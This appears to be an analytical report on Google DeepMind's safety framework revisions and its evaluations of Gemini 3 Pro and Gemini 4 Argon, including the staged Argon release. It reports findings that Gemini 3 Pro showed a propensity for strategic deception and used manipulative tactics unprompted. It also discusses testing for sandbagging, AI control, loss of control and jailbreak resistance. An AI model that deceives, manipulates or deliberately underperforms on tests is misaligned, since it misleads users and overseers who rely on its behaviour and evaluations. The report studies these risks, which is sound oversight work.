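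The company also retired its older hacking suite, saying it added little information. The suite had been its main test for the cyber-autonomy level, which it removed in v3.0. Deep Think had solved 73 of 76 easy tasks and all 13 medium ones, but only 3 of 13 hard ones. When the company removed the level, its models were improving at the relevant tasks but were still well short of the level by its own measure.

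The company tested for manipulation, a risk v3.0 of the framework had just added, in an experiment with 610 people in the UK, smaller than the study it later published. Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than written arguments did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. It used manipulative tactics more often than 2.5 Pro, even when it had not been asked to persuade anyone. The company found no sign that this made it more effective and said it would keep monitoring this.

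Under v3.0, a model reaches the lower ML R&D level only if it *has* accelerated AI research. But the company still relied mainly on RE-Bench, which measures what a model *can* do, and repeated the argument it had made about 2.5 Pro. In practice, it was still applying something like the old standard, which critics of the new wording would prefer.

On misalignment, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". The company accepted the finding but judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation. This argument is the simpler of the two safety cases in the deceptive alignment section of v2.0. The company had called that section "illustrative only" two months earlier, but it used the section's reasoning to explain why the model was safe to release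 despite the finding.

### Why the reports reveal little about learning

Google DeepMind wrote all of these documents itself. They are good evidence of which tests it ran, and reasonable evidence of the results, since outside testers examined some of the same abilities. They are much weaker evidence of why it changed its rules.

Part of the difficulty is that the company, with good reason, withheld the details of its weapons scenarios to avoid helping attackers. It also left out the exact alert thresholds in most cases, so a reader cannot check whether a threshold changed between two models.

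Model cards are also a selective record, because they describe only models that the company released. If a safety review stopped a release or sent a model back for more work, there would be no card to record it. The published cards may therefore make the reviews look less demanding than they were. They could equally hide reviews that approved whatever the product teams wanted.

Minutes of the council's meetings, successive drafts of a safety case, or a dated record of each alert threshold would help settle this. The company could probably publish the threshold records for tests that don't involve secret attack scenarios.

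### Gemini 4 Argon's limited release

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that Google would withhold it from the public for now. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that people who protect computer systems would get it first.

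Such a release is meant to give defenders time. If a model is very good at finding weaknesses in software, defenders can use it to fix some of them before attackers get similar help.

The restriction lasted thirteen days, which is enough time to find and fix some serious flaws but not to secure most of the software that people depend on. It ended on 13 October, when Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in a second post, *Gemini 4 Argon*. On the same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

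According to press reports, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the critical levels for biological weapons and cyberattacks. If the reports are right, Argon was the first of these models for which Google could not rule out the cyber level. Google's safety report is consistent with these reports, since Google tested its misuse safeguards in those two areas and not for manipulation. That alone does not confirm them, because Google also kept safeguards in both areas for Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached neither level.

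### What Google examined in Argon

The October safety report is far longer than the 2.5 Pro card. Google assessed both the critical and the tracked level for weapons, as v3.1 requires. It assessed only the critical levels for cyberattacks and manipulation, because v3.1 has no tracked levels for those areas. Google included independent outside testing in all three areas.

In the weapons chapter, Google also examined whether the model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. The Gemini 2.5 cards had no such section. The question matters well beyond weapons, because the framework relies heavily on arguments that a model cannot do something dangerous. Those arguments depend on the model's motives if it can hide an ability, since a low score is then reassuring only when the company has reason to think the model was trying.

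Google devoted about as much space to loss of control as to the three kinds of misuse together. It assessed the critical and tracked levels, then made three broader assessments:

- **AI research.** Google found that people remained involved even where parts of the work were becoming automated. It now looked at the pace of its own research and not just at benchmark scores, which is the approach that v3.1 describes.
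- **Loss of control as a whole.** Google set out the scope of its assessment, its main findings and the key assumptions behind them. Stating the assumptions is useful because it gives critics something specific to attack.
- **Alignment.** Google examined, among other things, whether the model cheats, exploits loopholes in its instructions or does more than it should.

In May 2024, the framework already had levels for AI research but did not cover a model acting against its operators. Learning partly explains the change, but the report's headings also suggest outside influence. The framework's own categories are misuse, ML R&D and misalignment, while the report's main risk headings are weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's Code requires signatories to cover the same four risks, and the name of its relevant chapter matches "Safety & Security" in the report's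 title.

Google used several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to behave safely, added protections that operate while the model is in use, monitored accounts after launch and ran a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. It also listed "AI control", which means monitoring and restricting the model itself in case it acts against its operators.

Google then tested how much dangerous material the misuse safeguards covered and how well they resisted jailbreaks of differing severity. The coverage tests included all four types of weapon, while the jailbreak tests concentrated on chemical and biological harm and cyberattacks. This was more systematic than the testing that the Deep Think card describes in general terms.

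### Did the review shape the release?

Argon may be the best example of a safety review visibly changing a release. Version 3.1 of the framework requires an approved safety case even for a limited release at a misuse level, so a governance body could have approved release to a small group of defenders first, and to the general public only after the safeguards had passed further tests.

Google could also have staged the release for other reasons. It may have needed time to prepare its products, or wanted the attention that a model too powerful for the public attracts. If Google strengthened the safeguards or completed important tests between 30 September and 13 October, the review probably mattered. The limited release was closer to an ordinary product launch if Google had planned both dates from the start and nothing else changed.

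The company does not appear to have cited rivals' safeguards as a reason for the earlier releases. In the Deep Think card, it compared its model with OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 on mathematics and coding, but not on safety. It accepted the risk from Gemini 3 Pro because the model had not reached any critical level, so it did not need the comparison with rivals' safeguards that v3.0 had just introduced.

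The press reported that Argon may have reached two misuse levels. If it did, the comparison with rival models could matter for the first time. The misuse chapters have separate sections on threats, tests and safeguards but none on rival models, though Google may have made the comparison in one of those sections or in an unpublished safety case.
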